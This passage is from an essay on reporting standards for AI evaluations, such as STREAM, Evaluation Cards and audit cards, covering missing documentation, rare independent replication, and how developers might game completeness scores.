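Part of the gap may come from the software, which gathers results from leaderboards, testing tools and contributors. It may count a setting as missing when the setting appears in a developer's PDF but not on a leaderboard. The temperature may also be missing because some models don't let users set it.

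The same caution applies to the finding that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the expected documentation. The software takes most of its information about benchmarks from automatically generated summaries, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark therefore had no summary, and it may be well documented elsewhere.

Independent confirmation of a result is rare. 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. The paper gives two rates of disagreement for the rest. Scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the combinations with several reporters, but in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%) when the researchers counted only measurements reported by more than one organisation. The introduction gives only the higher rate, so a reader who stops there could easily think that half of all published scores are in dispute.

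The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, which could easily put two careful evaluators' scores that far apart on a short test. Different settings can have the same effect, and reports omit so many settings that readers often can't tell whether chance or settings caused the gap.

### Do checklists improve reporting?

McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT as an example of a standard that helped an established field, along with preregistration in the social sciences and reproducibility checklists in machine learning. In medicine, journals that endorse CONSORT have tended to publish more complete trial reports than other journals, although those reports often still omit important details. Most of this evidence comes from comparing journals or time periods. Strict editors may be more likely both to endorse CONSORT and to demand complete reports, so the difference may overstate the checklist's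 effect.

An AI standard could easily have a smaller effect than CONSORT. A medical journal can refuse a paper until its authors supply the missing items, but nobody has that power over a developer's system card. VERSIO-AI, the checklist for academic papers, would let journal editors refuse incomplete AI papers, but most reports on the newest models never go to a journal. A customer or regulator could also refuse to consider a report that lacks certain items.

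The two studies of model reports don't show whether AI checklists work, because they measured reporting before the standards could have had much effect. A better test would compare developers' reports from before and after they adopted a standard, and check whether those reports changed more than the reports of developers that didn't adopt it. Assessors should not know which developers adopted the standard. Even then, developers that choose to adopt a standard may already be trying to improve their reporting. A journal or conference could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which authors have to complete a checklist.

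*Evaluation Cards* describes forms as hard work to fill in and notes that developers have generally not taken up this kind of documentation, so its software extracts the information automatically. But software can extract only what someone has published. If a temperature setting wasn't published, the software can flag it as missing but can't recover it.

### Whether a complete report means a good test

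STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. Audit card scores work the same way, so a report could get full marks for outside review by openly stating and justifying that there was none.

Suppose Agent K's evaluator published the build date, the effort setting, the number of tasks and runs, the judge's instructions, and the overall rate of 2% with an interval of 1.1% to 3.6%. The report would satisfy many of STREAM's criteria if an assessor applied them to agents. But the 2% would still be misleading, because it combines a rate of 8% with one of 0.5%. STREAM's criterion on alternative testing conditions might reveal this, but an evaluator could satisfy every other criterion and still publish the figure.

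More complete reports can improve tests indirectly by exposing their weaknesses. OpenAI stated that its virology questions had one correct answer each, so outsiders could see that the tie between o3 and o1 might be due to the format. If OpenAI had reported only "59% on a virology test", outsiders could not have known which version of the test to compare the score with.

This works only if the report is honest. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated its diesel emissions tests and that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A checklist would not have stopped either company from entering false information. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that auditors' disclosures are difficult to verify, and note that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and sometimes the courts. A specific false statement is at least easier to disprove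 than a vague one. If auditors report that five people checked 300 transcripts, an investigator can ask for those people's names and labels.

### Costs, box-ticking and gaming

Full reporting is most burdensome for small evaluators. Staufer and colleagues concede that audit cards take time from auditors who are already short of it, and may leave less time for the audit itself. Amironesei and Dunietz likewise expect longer documentation to take more work, although a thorough record can save work later.

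The extra work is smaller than the length of the checklists suggests. Agent K's logs already contain the build date, effort setting, tools, run counts and dropped runs, and a funding statement takes a few minutes to write. STREAM comes with a three-page template, and Reed and colleagues note that developers could fill some gaps by copying details such as the number of questions from a benchmark's original paper. Recruiting experts for a human baseline is expensive, but under STREAM an evaluator can instead explain why there isn't one and offer another comparison. A small evaluator who can't do everything should start with whatever could change the conclusion, such as the 60 dropped runs, before describing the team's qualifications.

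Long reports also take up readers' time. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers read evaluation reports only at a high level, and that auditors currently use them more. *Evaluation Cards* therefore has a summary mode, which turns a list of missing settings into a plain sentence: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

A more serious objection is that an evaluator can answer every question in a checklist without revealing anything. For example, "We used standard elicitation techniques" mentions elicitation but wouldn't help anyone repeat the test. STREAM's rubric reduces this problem by listing the elements each answer must contain, though Reed and colleagues found that assessors couldn't avoid some subjective judgement when applying it.

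Developers could also game a public score. If all 28 fields that *Evaluation Cards* uses to measure completeness counted equally, a developer could reach 50% by filling in the 14 easiest and omitting the awkward ones. A count of STREAM criteria has the same weakness. The o3 report on ProtocolQA and the Claude Opus 4 report on LAB-Bench each satisfied 11 criteria at least partially, but their omissions may differ in importance.

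*Evaluation Cards* avoids some of this by listing what is missing without giving grades or rankings, but a developer with many gaps then faces less pressure to fill them. Assessors could instead publish the result for every criterion with their reasons, as Reed and colleagues did, and name a few items that every report must have. A buyer could then see that a report lacks confidence intervals, whatever its total score.

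Rigid criteria can also conflict with good judgement. Some developers prefer to weigh all the evidence together and may resist naming in advance the results that would change their conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons for this. They suggest that developers publish an indicative, non-binding list of results that would signal a higher risk than expected, and explain any later change of mind. A developer could still explain away a bad result, but readers would know that it had once considered that result a warning sign.
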